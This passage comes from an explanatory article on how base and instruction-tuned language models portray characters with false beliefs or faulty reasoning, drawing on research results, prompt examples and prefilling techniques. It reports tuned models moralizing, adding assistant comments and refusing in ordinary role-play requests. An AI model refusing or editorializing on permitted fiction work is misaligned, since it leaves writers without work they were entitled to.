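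This prediction is an inference, and there is good reason to doubt half of it. The result from Hu and colleagues doesn't separate questions most people get right from questions most get wrong, and many of the questions ask for opinions, which have no correct answer. Tuning helps where people agree, but if it also pulls models toward the truth, popular misconceptions might be an exception. Most physicists of Darwin's time believed in the aether, as the simulated Darwin did, yet tuned models playing him abandoned the belief when challenged. The prediction about scattered errors is safer because it fits the results for people like Ms. Huang, whose guesses about aluminum varied far more with a base model.

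Hu and colleagues also found that above about 10 billion parameters, tuned models generally had better overall results than their base versions. This seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, but the two kinds of model did different tasks. The researchers read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer options. They asked the tuned models to state percentages, such as 30 percent for A and 70 percent for B, because this worked better for those models.

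As with the Norwegian fifth-graders, a model that estimates well how many people get a question wrong may still answer correctly whenever it plays one of those people. The five best models on the two sets of factual questions were all tuned, and scored between 44 and 58. A writer could still use such a model's knowledge of common mistakes by asking it which wrong answers are common and then assigning one to the character.

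The same may be true of conspiracy theories. Hu and colleagues say even the best models often do worse than an equal split, which would score zero, on subjects including conspiracy beliefs. But in their results, the five best models scored between 16 and 33 on those beliefs. All five did score below zero on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others. More reasoning made little difference overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without it and 39.5 with it.

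### Speaking in a character's voice

Predicting a choice is quite different from writing what a character says. The closest comparison to fictional dialogue comes from *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), which tested six matched pairs of base and tuned models. Each model completed short first-person statements in free text. In one, the speaker is a Republican who dislikes Democrats, and the text stops just before the speaker gives an opinion of them. Other statements covered gender, race, religion, sexuality and favorite color, with speakers who liked, disliked or felt neutral about the group in question. GPT-4o then labeled the completions.

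When both versions got the same text, the tuned models often stopped speaking as the character. They commented as an AI assistant in about two-thirds of their replies, compared with less than 1 percent for the base models, and moralized in about 40 percent, compared with about 1 percent. Instructing the tuned models not to editorialize or respond as an AI assistant reduced the assistant comments to almost a quarter of replies but made outright refusals more common. The base models refused about 2 percent of the time.

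Even with that instruction, the tuned models' replies matched the character's stated attitude about 60 percent of the time, compared with nearly 80 percent for the base models. A third of the prompts called for dislike, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative, compared with only about 9 percent of the tuned models' replies.

Offensive opinions account for only part of this. Some of the largest gaps in giving an opinion at all involved speakers with views about favorite colors, such as one who dislikes people whose favorite color is green. Opinions of the political parties showed almost no gap. A tuned model may therefore have trouble with a character who is merely silly, which matters for comedy. But when the researchers asked the same speakers about cargo shorts, which had nothing to do with the prompt, the tuned models were slightly better at giving an opinion. Lyman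 and colleagues connect this with earlier research suggesting that tuned models are better at unusual combinations of traits.

All of these characters have attitudes, but none makes a factual mistake or a bad inference. The results apply most directly to unwanted disclaimers, which resemble the assistant comments and moralizing that Lyman and colleagues counted. It is reasonable to expect fewer disclaimers from a base model.

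A second experiment by the same researchers shows the disadvantages of base models. They gave each model the backgrounds of 1,322 people from an earlier survey and asked for four words describing the supporters of each American party. Most of the tuned models stopped after four words, but most of the base models kept writing, sometimes repeating a sentence about the speaker until they reached the length limit. One large base model usually assigned itself the other party as well.

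The base models' words were more negative than those of real people, and the tuned models' words were more positive. A base model might similarly turn a prejudiced or foolish character into a caricature, so a model that refuses less often won't necessarily portray the character better.

### Evidence that tuning does no harm, or helps

*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) contradicts the general pattern. It compares the original GPT-3 base model with an instruction-tuned version and a version trained with human feedback, testing them on subject-verb agreement, whether a sentence is acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The version trained with human feedback was the most like people, "including in the errors it commits." It was also more uncertain where people differed more.

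Psycholinguistics is one of the two areas where Binz and colleagues found the greatest harm from tuning, so the conflict is real. The age of the models may explain part of the conflict. The gap in the Qwen family was close to zero in Qwen2 and grew later, so early tuning may have done little damage, or even helped a base model identify the task. The kind of error also matters. Someone who says "the key to the cabinets are missing" has made a grammatical slip, and a model that reproduces such slips might still be unable to portray a man who believes the moon landings were faked.

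Tuning can also add errors. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues that found instruction tuning introduced cognitive biases absent from the base models. Binz and colleagues cite research with the opposite result, in which early models showed human-like biases that later, more heavily tuned models lost. A tuned model's characters may therefore be irrational in some respects and too rational in others. A writer who needs a particular bias, such as overconfidence, should test for it rather than assume that tuning removes all biases.

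Tuning may not matter much for characters who are mistaken because they missed something. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 base and tuned models on short stories that work like the Maxi test. In one, Marta moves David's wine from the garage to the fridge while he is out. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the," and the model should give "garage" a higher probability than "fridge." In other versions, David sees the wine being moved, and the correct answer is "fridge."

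The models were right 56.4 percent of the time on average, and the best was right 74.5 percent of the time. Chance is 50 percent, and people were right 82.7 percent of the time. Trott and colleagues tested whether a model's size, amount of training text, or instruction tuning predicted its accuracy. Only size had a statistically significant effect, with accuracy rising about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B were both among the best performers.

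Tuning may still have an effect too small to detect in 41 models. The unfinished-sentence format may also have lowered the tuned models' scores slightly. Their average rose from 59.4 to 62 percent when they got a question in their own chat template instead, although the highest score didn't improve.

These stories are closer to fiction than most of the evidence, because the model has to track what a character knows. But the model only has to supply one word, and it learned nothing in training about where David's wine is. Playing someone who is wrong about the melting point of aluminum would require it to set aside a fact about the world.

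In the study, both people and models were more likely to name the old location after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after a sentence in which David looks for it. The word "thinks" apparently suggests that the person may be wrong. Using it in a raw completion prompt could help set up a character's mistake, but it makes the old location a more likely answer even when the character knows about the move.

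### Which model suits which character

Base versions are generally available only for open-weight models, so a writer who wants a leading proprietary system will have to use a tuned model. Where both versions exist, it's best to compare the base and tuned versions of the same model, because a difference between a small base model and a much larger tuned one may come from size rather than from tuning. The suggestions below are starting points, and most are inferences from research on real people.

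| Character | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary person guessing at facts | Base | Base models are better where people's answers vary widely. |
| A pupil with one exact faulty rule, like Raphael | Tuned, with the rule written out | Stronger tuned models follow such a profile better in classroom role-play. The studies didn't test base models. |
| Someone with a popular misconception | Both | Tuning helps where people agree, but it may also pull the character toward the truth. |
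| Someone who must defend a false belief | Both | Tuned models often retract such beliefs. The challenge test has no results for base models. |
| Someone who missed an event in the story | The larger model | Size predicted accuracy, and tuning had no clear effect. |
| Someone whose grudges lead to bad decisions | Base | Base models predict people much better once there is a history. |
| Someone petty, prejudiced or absurdly opinionated | Base | Base models moralize and refuse less, but they may exaggerate. |
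| Someone with an unusual mix of traits, or a scene with strict requirements | Tuned | Tuned models follow instructions better and know when to stop. |

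## Getting the character from a base model by raw completion

A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. If a writer tells it to play an eight-year-old who can't subtract, it may continue with more instructions, or with a forum thread about homework. The writer has to start a document in which such a child would speak, and stop where the child's next words belong. Kang and colleagues prompted their base models this way. For Reddit discussions, the prompt contained the thread's title and earlier comments, each with its author's username, and ended with the username of the person whose comment the model had to write.

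### Writing the document

The document should be one that prints people's words without correcting them, such as an interview, a diary, a forum thread or a short story. An encyclopedia is a poor choice because its editors remove errors. A handbook of common errors makes a mistake likely, but the next sentence will probably explain the mistake.

Next, the document has to establish who is speaking. A few facts about age and education barely helped in the Psych-201 experiments, but a fuller life story may do more. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, had base models write life stories in answer to open questions such as "Tell me about yourself," then placed a story before survey questions. The stories conveyed the speaker's values and way of talking as well as details such as a hometown. Base models came closer to the spread of answers in Pew Research Center opinion surveys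 with these stories than with other descriptions of a person. Kang later extended the stories into long interviews and had a tuned model reject unsuitable ones, which made the simulated people more consistent.

These tests measured opinions, so they don't show that a life story makes a character's mistakes more realistic. A writer who already has some of the character's dialogue can use that instead, since Kang and colleagues found that short samples of a person's own speech can also establish who is talking.

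The document should then include earlier mistakes of the right kind. In the invented example of a weak and a strong pupil, one mistake made the weak pupil 91 percent likely under the base model's weights, and a second would make him about 99 percent likely. This is only a prediction, and a sample mistake made some tuned models' characters more accurate, so the results need checking.

Kang and colleagues advise asking a simulated person what they just did instead of what they will do, because people's plans often differ from their actions. In the prompt below, which is an untested example, Raphael has therefore already done the sums.

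> **Chapter 4: Children talk through their sums**
>
> *I have printed the children's words exactly as the recorder caught them.*
>
> Raphael is eight. I asked him to tell me about himself. "I'm in Mrs. Ortiz's class," he said. "I've got a dog called Biscuit and he's older than me. My brother does the hard sums but I'm fast at take-aways. You just take the little number from the big number."
>
> I gave him a page of subtractions and asked him to talk while he worked. The first was 52 − 38. "Eight take away two is six," he said. "Five take away three is two. Twenty-six." He drew a star next to it.
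>
> The second was 431 − 150. "One take away nothing is one. Five take away three is two. Four take away one is three. Three hundred and twenty-one." I asked whether he was sure. "Yeah," he said. "I did all of them."
>
> The third was 325 − 74. "Five take away four is one.

The heading and the note present the text as a book that quotes children without correcting their speech. The heading doesn't mention mistakes, because that might lead the narrator to explain them. Raphael's account of himself shows how he talks. In it he states his faulty rule proudly, because a child who called it a mistake would probably have stopped using it.

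Raphael applies the rule in a different column in each of the two completed sums. In the first, the rule goes wrong in the ones place and gives 26 instead of 14. In the second, it goes wrong in the tens place and gives 321 instead of 281. Two errors from the same rule make it less likely that Raphael simply slipped. The question about whether he is sure gives the model an example of him standing by an answer and of an interviewer who doesn't correct him.

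The prompt stops just before the correct method and Raphael's rule give different answers. Both give one for five minus four, so the writer hasn't made the mistake for him. The prompt should end at the period, with no space after it, because many models' tokens include the space before a word, and a trailing space can disrupt the continuation.

A base model will often keep writing after the character has finished, so the writer should set it to stop at the closing quotation mark. Kang and colleagues stopped theirs at any text that marked a new speaker, then trimmed anything after the first reply. They also drew eight continuations from each prompt, a reasonable number to start with. If Raphael gets 251 in most of the writer's continuations, the document probably needs another example of his rule. The chosen continuation becomes part of the document, and the next sum can follow. A correct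 answer left in by accident will make later correct answers more likely.

### How closely base models match human speech

The best evidence that raw completion produces humanlike speech comes from Kang and colleagues, who had models write a real person's next turn in conversations from five collections. Reddit contains discussions between strangers. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat contain people's conversations with chatbots. In MultiWOZ, one person helps another with tasks such as booking a restaurant, and in DialOp, two people plan a trip.

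The researchers compared the results using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two sets of texts match. A separate model first converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program sorts similar replies into bins. P is the share of human replies in each bin, and Q is the share of the model's replies. The program then blends the two,

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q,

and calculates two quantities for every λ between 0 and 1:

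x = exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)) and y = exp(−c · KL(P‖R)).

KL is the same measure of difference used in the formula for preference training, and c is a fixed scaling constant. The points (x, y) trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. A model scores lower if it writes things people rarely say or misses things they do say, so a model that only repeated the most typical human reply would score badly.

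Kang and colleagues name seven matched pairs, but their full results cover six, leaving out Mistral 7B. The table gives the lowest and highest scores in each group.

| Conversations | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

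The base version of Llama 3.1 8B accounts for the low scores on the two chatbot collections. All the other base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on the first three collections. Across all five collections, the base model scored higher than its tuned version in 28 of 30 comparisons. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5 models on MultiWOZ.

A high MAUVE score doesn't mean a character makes the right mistakes. "Three hundred and fifty-one" and "two hundred and fifty-one" are so similar in meaning that MAUVE would probably put them in the same bin. MAUVE also compares the two sets of replies as a whole, without the conversations they came from, so shuffling a model's replies among the conversations wouldn't change the score.

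A second measure, perplexity, does take the conversation into account. It is the exponential of the average penalty per token, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. On Reddit, the base version of Qwen3 14B had a perplexity of 13.3 on people's comments and 21.2 on its own. The tuned version was much more certain of its own comments, with a perplexity of 3.3, but predicted people's comments far less well, with a perplexity of 86.0.

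The eight continuations from a base model also varied more than those from a tuned model, which gives a writer more to choose from. On Reddit, the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct replies in a set, was 6.2 to 6.5 for base models and 3.3 to 5.1 for tuned models.

One of the Reddit examples happens to feature an incompetent character, a *Team Fortress 2* player who defends his favorite role and admits that he often dies because he is bad at it. The base version of Mistral Small 24B continued, "Ty, maybe im just disappointed that im not better." This sounds like the same discouraged player, but his incompetence was already in the prompt, and the reply contains no mistake about the game.

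In the trip-planning conversations, each traveler had a private list of preferences, much like a character description. When the other person opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the human traveler and the base model said they were well, while the tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Tuned models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. This was partly because tuned models repeated the list's wording, which made their preferences easier to count. Even so, a tuned model might announce a character's misconception at the first opportunity, while a base model would be more likely to let it come up naturally.

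### Using a tuned model to choose

Some of a base model's continuations won't suit the scene. Kang and colleagues propose a tandem method, in which the base model writes several candidates and a tuned model picks one. The tuned model has to copy its choice exactly, so it can't rewrite the line in its own style. In one version, the tuned model first plans what the speaker believes, wants and intends to do, then scores the candidates. In the other, it checks the candidates in order and takes the first that meets every criterion on a list.

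Selection had mixed effects on MAUVE. The table shows the results when the tuned Qwen3 14B chose among candidates from the base version of Mistral Small 24B.

| Conversations | Base model alone | Tandem |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DialOp | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The large gain on MultiWOZ didn't carry over to the base version of Qwen3 14B. When that model wrote the candidates, selection lowered its MultiWOZ score from 0.71 to 0.40. Selection also reduced variety, with the Vendi score for Mistral's Reddit comments falling from 6.2 to 5.4. Kang and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that the tandem method gives the best overall accuracy and diversity.

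When a tuned model selects among a base model's continuations, the main danger for a mistaken character is that it will pick the correct answers. Suppose Raphael makes his mistake in 70 percent of the base model's continuations, and the tuned model picks a correct answer whenever one is available. With eight candidates, selection alone would reduce his error rate from 70 percent to about 6 percent (0.7⁸), because he would be wrong only when all eight were wrong.

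The same arithmetic helps the writer if the selector looks for the mistake. If only 20 percent of continuations contain it, a batch of eight will include at least one with the mistake 83 percent of the time. Kang and colleagues didn't measure whether the selected replies were correct, so it's unclear which effect is stronger. Telling the selector to pick the most sensible reply seems risky. It would be safer to state Raphael's rule and ask for a reply in which he reaches 351 and doesn't correct himself.

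For this sum, a text search for "351" or "three hundred and fifty-one" would work in place of a tuned selector. A tuned selector might label correct steps as errors, as o1 did when it played a weak pupil. A search won't show whether the line sounds like Raphael, so a person should still read the results.

If the writer always selects a continuation with a mistake, a character who should sometimes succeed never will. The writer could instead decide at random, using a realistic error rate, whether the character gets each question right, and then choose a continuation that matches.

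### Facts that a base model can't unknow

Kang and colleagues argue strongly for base models, but they acknowledge that both base and tuned models struggle to "unknow" things. Pretraining text includes Wikipedia and many books, and giving the model a character doesn't remove what it learned from them, so it is hard to reproduce the difficulties a less knowledgeable person would have with a task. It can also be hard to make a model attempt a problem using a wrong method that a real person might use.

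Base models reproduce many false or incomplete facts and faulty methods typical of people, but Kang and colleagues write that they usually do so less often than people do. This claim is the main evidence that raw completion only partly remedies hyper-accuracy. No figures or experiment accompany the claim, so the size of the gap is unknown and may differ between kinds of mistake.

Part of the gap may come from how people write. People who post an answer online can look it up first, and those who have no idea often won't post at all. So a model that predicted written text perfectly might still make fewer mistakes than people do when a teacher or a detective questions them in person.

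If this is right, raw completion should work better for false beliefs and faulty rules than for plain ignorance. A writer can put Raphael's rule in the document for the model to pick up, but can't put in the absence of a fact. If a character doesn't know the melting point of aluminum, the writer may have to choose a wrong figure in advance or have the character say something earlier that leads to one.

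Kang and colleagues are exploring a different solution, in which a tuned supervisor estimates how likely it is that a person with the character's background would know a fact. If the base model uses the fact, the supervisor accepts the reply with that probability. Otherwise it has the base model try again without the fact. They have not yet reported any results.

As described, this method could make a character too ignorant. Suppose 30 percent of third-graders would know an answer, and the base model's third-grader gives it 60 percent of the time. If the supervisor accepts 30 percent of those correct answers and every retry produces a wrong one, the character will be right only 18 percent of the time. To reach 30 percent, the supervisor would have to accept half of the correct answers, so it needs the base model's error rate as well as the children's. A base model may also ignore an instruction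 not to use a fact, and changing the document would then be better.

### Other ways a continuation can fail

A base model can drift away from the scene. In one WildChat example, a person has been asking a chatbot whether it is ChatGPT 4. The person's real next message was "What version are you," but the base version of Mistral Small 24B wrote "How can we make you the me?" In a story, a base model might start a new chapter or introduce a stranger. Short continuations make this easier to manage because the writer can discard a bad one before generating the next.

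The model may also portray the character less consistently as the text gets longer. Kang and colleagues warn that base models can lose track of a speaker's state of mind and intentions, though they didn't measure how quickly this happens. They also note that most dialogue in training data is short or spread out over time. A sensible precaution is to have Raphael occasionally repeat his rule in his own words, and to keep several of his wrong answers within the model's context window.

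Base models can produce harmful content because nobody has trained them to avoid it. Some scenes need that content, such as one with a bigot whose beliefs are both hateful and false. In other scenes, Kang and colleagues suggest that the tuned selector could filter it out, but a selector instructed broadly to avoid offense might also remove the character's false beliefs.

Some base models learn to write like assistants before any post-training. VentureBeat reports that developers typically add instruction data during the second and third phases of pretraining. If Raphael gives a numbered explanation of borrowing, this may be the cause. A writer can reduce the risk by avoiding the labels "User" and "Assistant," which suggest a chatbot conversation, and by choosing a document type that existed before chatbots.

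### Base models available in late 2026

Several large base models are free to download, but few writers have the hardware to run them. They use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold them. The table therefore also includes a smaller model from the experiments of Kang and colleagues.

| Base model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
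|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| Trinity-Large-Base | 398 billion | 13 billion |
| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | 398 billion | 13 billion |
| Mistral Small 24B Base | 24 billion | 24 billion |

DeepSeek's two V4 base models can each handle a million tokens of text, enough for a very long life story, though the model may still fall out of character partway through. DeepSeek stores most of the parameters as eight-bit numbers, so Flash-Base needs roughly 284 gigabytes of memory and Pro-Base about 1.6 terabytes.

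TrueBase is the most interesting of these models for avoiding assistant-style text. The American company Arcee AI announced three versions from one training run in *Trinity Large*. It saved TrueBase after 10 trillion tokens, before adding any instruction data. The ordinary base version continued to 17 trillion, and the third version had some post-training and was ready for chat. A researcher could give all three the same scene and see in which version a character's mistakes begin to disappear. But TrueBase also had less training than the ordinary base version, so instruction data might not be the only cause of a difference between those two.

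TrueBase may have learned from machine-written text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee trained the model on web data and synthetic data (text generated by other programs). Some of the synthetic text could carry an assistant's habits even if it contains no instructions.

### Models trained on human dialogue

UserLM-8b is one of the models in *Flipping the Dialogue* that write the human side of a conversation. Microsoft researchers made it by training the base version of Llama 3 8B on about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They tested whether simulated users would give away answers they shouldn't know. In the test, the user asks a question with several possible answers, such as one about the nickname of the monster that Beauty loved. The assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user to supply the answer.

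UserLM-8b avoided answering the question its character had asked 94 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for GPT-4o prompted to act as a user. GPT-4o apparently reverted to helping, even though the person it was playing had asked the question to learn the answer. UserLM-8b also kept to its original request more often when the assistant suggested something else (95 percent, compared with 71 percent).

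This is good evidence that training on human dialogue reduces one kind of leakage. But the test counted any reply that named one or two of the options as an attempt to answer, so a user who confidently said "satellite" would have failed. UserLM-8b is good at withholding answers, but nobody has tested how well it plays someone who gives a wrong one. Its training also covers only people typing to a chatbot, who have little in common with a sheriff or a Victorian naturalist.

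*Flipping the Dialogue* also contains evidence against using a base model without further training. On a separate collection of conversations, the base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 90 on people's messages, while the tuned version had 40. Adding a summary of what the person wanted lowered these to 41 and 36. Kang and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat, where the base version had a perplexity of 4.3 and the tuned version 5.3.

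The amount of context probably explains at least part of the conflict. Kang and colleagues left out the opening messages and gave the model the conversation so far. The other test included opening messages, where the base model had little or nothing to continue. A base model needs a substantial piece of text before the character speaks, and with only a one-line prompt it may do worse than a tuned model.

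Newer models of this kind are available. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0 and compares it with several others, including HumanLM-Opinion. HumanLM's developers used reinforcement learning to match people's goals, opinions and emotions. That might help with a character who holds a false belief, but the comparison tests how well the models simulate people using assistants, so it doesn't show whether the training helps with such characters.

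### Models trained only on old text

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to act as if it lived in an earlier period doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. To portray a character from the past, a writer can instead use a model trained only on old text, which has much less later knowledge to suppress. If nearly all of that text assumes that continents stay put, the model doesn't need instructions to write as if they do.

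The largest historical language model described in the announcement *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), has about seven billion parameters, and its training text stops at 1913. Both teams released base and tuned versions. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, also lists Ranke-4B, a family of smaller models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

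The model's training cutoff has to come before the character's mistake was corrected, preferably well before. Talkie's training text includes 25 years of writing published after Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity, so it may contain many doubts about the aether. TypewriterLM is a better choice for Darwin because most of its text comes from the nineteenth century, though its cutoff is still 31 years after his death. Dating the document, for example with a letter headed "Down House, 1881," should help either model write from the right period.

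Some later knowledge also gets into these models. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released version contains knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, one of them about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that began before 1913 and continued for decades. Later issues entered the training data because the library records gave only each journal's starting date.

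These leaks seem to be rare. Luo and colleagues asked historical models about 1,744 events and found that none could correctly date and explain more than 0.1 percent of those after its cutoff. But the models also did badly on events before their cutoffs. The tuned version of talkie got 34.5 percent of these right, its base version 2.9 percent, and the base version of TypewriterLM 0.9 percent. A model that recalls so little could contain later facts that the test didn't bring out. The base versions may have done badly because the test asked direct questions instead of giving them a document to continue.

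The low scores create a different problem for fiction, because a weak model may make a Victorian doctor ignorant of things that any doctor of his time knew. He should be wrong about some medicine but know a great deal about the rest. Historical models are also less coherent over long conversations. Yakura and colleagues built their experiment with talkie around short, structured tasks partly for this reason, so these models probably work best for brief scenes.

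The base versions are the safer choice for period beliefs, because post-training can introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during training, and an earlier version answered in lists afterward. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by limiting TypewriterLM's training answers to words from the historical passage each was based on, plus a few common function words. Both models can also produce views that modern readers find offensive.

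None of these studies challenged a historical character on a false belief, so there is no defend rate to compare with the 14 percent for Llama's fine-tuned characters. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection already includes the models for such a test, talkie and a base model with the same design and amount of computation but modern training text. A researcher could give both the same scene from 1881, have another character object to the aether, and count how often Darwin defends it.

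## Getting the character from a tuned model by prefilling and other means

Writers who can't run a suitable base model must use a tuned one to portray a mistaken character. On many services, prefilling is the closest they can get to raw completion. Several developers recommend it for role-play, but no published experiment appears to test whether it makes a character's mistakes more faithful. Its benefit here is inferred from how models generate text and from research on what tuning changes.

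### What a prefill changes

Each token in a reply depends on the ones before it. If c is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

P(y₁ … yₙ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

A prefill supplies the reply's first few tokens in the character's words, so the reply can't open with a disclaimer or "Great question!" The tuned model still generates the later tokens, but it predicts them from a text in which the character has begun to speak, and perhaps begun to make a mistake. Given the same preceding tokens, the model computes the same probabilities whether it or the user wrote them.

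Suppose a tuned model playing Raphael starts to apply his faulty rule in 20 percent of its replies. It gets the sum wrong in 90 percent of those replies and in 5 percent of the others, so his error rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22 percent. If the writer prefills the faulty step, the rate rises to 90 percent. But if the model usually abandons the rule halfway and finishes with the wrong answer only 30 percent of the time, prefilling raises the rate from 10 percent to 30. Prefilling therefore works best with a model that rarely starts a mistake but can carry one through.

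Developers have mostly suggested prefilling the character's name. In 2024, Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character* described a careers chatbot whose replies began with the tag "[Joe from AI Career Coach Co.]". The tag was supposed to force Claude to acknowledge that it was playing Joe. A year later, Anthropic still recommended such tags, especially for long conversations. This was practical advice, and it didn't cover how to specify the mistakes a character makes.

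Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases*, a guide for programmers, shows how much the wording of a prefilled speaker tag can matter. With the prefill "Shakespeare:", the model sometimes wrote a whole dialogue instead of one reply. "Assistant Shakespeare:" fixed this, but the result was, in the guide's words, "not exactly a roleplay." The final version used "Shakespeare:" again, with a system prompt asking for a single reply in dialogue and no comments, notes or disclaimers. Mistral AI recommends combining a prefill with instructions, because a prefill alone can produce unpredictable answers.

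### Three prefills for one scene

In this invented scene, someone in red boots has stolen a horse. Tom is innocent, but he owns red boots, as do four other men in town. In the persona prompt, Sheriff Pike settles on the first suspect who fits a clue and stops looking. His deputy asks who did it. The table shows three untested prefills for Pike's answer.

| Prefill | What the writer has supplied | What the model still has to produce |
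|---|---|---|
| "Pike:" | The speaker | The bad inference, the accusation and Pike's confidence in it |
| "Pike: The thief wore red boots and Tom's got red boots, so" | The speaker, the clue and the start of the inference | The conclusion that doesn't follow, and Pike's confidence in it |
| "Pike: Tom stole that horse. The boots prove it." | The speaker, the false accusation and the bad reason for it | Whatever Pike says next, including whether he sticks to his claim |

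Given only Pike's name, the model could easily write a careful sheriff who wants to question all five men. Pike would sound right but reason too well, like the nervous pupil that o1 played.

The second prefill leads Pike toward the mistake but stops before he makes it. The model can still avoid the mistake by writing "so we'd better find out where he was last night." If it does this often, the writer can extend the prefill to "so it was," which makes a cautious continuation less likely. The second prefill is probably the most useful of the three for fiction, because the model still has to write a conclusion that follows from Pike's way of thinking.

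The third version guarantees the accusation because the writer puts it in the prefill, so someone comparing models shouldn't give a model credit for that error. This version can only test whether the model lets the error stand.

### Which parts of a reply tuning alters

Prefilling should help most if tuning mainly affects how a reply begins. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found some support for this in models that are now old. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the reply so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

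The tuned model's chosen token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. The largest changes were mostly in words that set tone or structure, such as "Thank," "However," "Here" and "cannot," rather than words that carried facts. The two models also agreed more as the reply went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

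Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mostly teaches a model an assistant's style, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. In one example, the base model could answer a question fluently if its reply began as an assistant's might, with "Thank you for asking! The". Perhaps a tuned model would answer as a child would if its reply began as a child's might, but the experiment didn't test this, because it only gave the base model text that the tuned model had begun.

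Counting tokens can also make a change look less important than it is. In a 50-token reply, 7.8 percent is about four tokens, and Raphael's mistake may depend on only one. A tuned model that matched its base version on all the other tokens could still correct his subtraction.

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team tested the importance of such tokens directly in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems. On problems from a 2024 math contest, the base model's predictions were almost identical to one version's at more than 83 percent of positions, and to the other's at more than 98 percent.

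The researchers then swapped tokens between the models. Inserting a small share of a trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions gradually recovered the gains from training. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into a trained model's solutions made accuracy fall to the base model's level.

That second result is the closest thing to experimental support for prefilling a mistake, since a few words from outside undid the gain in correctness from training. But the swaps occurred throughout the solution, not just at the start. Failing a contest problem as often as a base model does is also very different from making Raphael's particular mistake every time.

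The Qwen team's results suggest that a prefill should end after the choice of method. Numbers and operators were common where the models agreed, while ordinary connecting words and terms for steps in reasoning were common where they disagreed. The method may therefore be set several words before the model writes a digit. If the prefill is "Five take away four is one. Then", the tuned model can still borrow in the next column. If it ends with "Then seven take away two is", Raphael has already started subtracting without borrowing. The same words can appear in both groups, so a writer has to look for the choice being made rather than a particular word.

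*Nudging* (2024) found that, in matched pairs from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo families, base and tuned models disagreed more often where the base model's next-token prediction was less certain. A base model has little basis for predicting what a character will guess as the melting point of aluminum, so tuning may influence that guess more than it influences the answer of a pupil who has just stated an exact rule. But training can also override confident base-model predictions, as it did in one of the trained models in *Sparse but Critical*.

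Other results cast doubt on whether tuning always leaves the rest of the reply unchanged. The Qwen team also trained a version of the same model to imitate example solutions, which is how instruction tuning works. Its predictions changed at many more positions throughout the response, although the changes were still larger near the start. Lin and colleagues had found few changes even in models with only this kind of tuning. The results may differ partly because Lin and colleagues looked at a token's rank, while the Qwen team looked at probabilities, which can shift a good deal without changing the top-ranked token.

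Newer methods may change a model more deeply. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that a method called RLRT promoted tokens with a base-model probability below 0.1% to first choice over ten times as often as the comparison methods did. The test used only 30 hard math prompts, but the result is a reason not to assume that the right opening will bring out something like the base model in every current system. None of these four studies examined characters.

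### What a prefill can't do

A prefill controls only the start of a reply, so the character can still correct himself later. If Raphael begins with a mistake and has a 10 percent chance of retracting it in each sentence that follows, the mistake has a 59 percent chance of surviving five more sentences (0.9⁵). Lin and colleagues also found that tuning makes the word "Remember" more likely, and this word often introduces a closing reminder to the user. A narrator's note about how to borrow would fit there.

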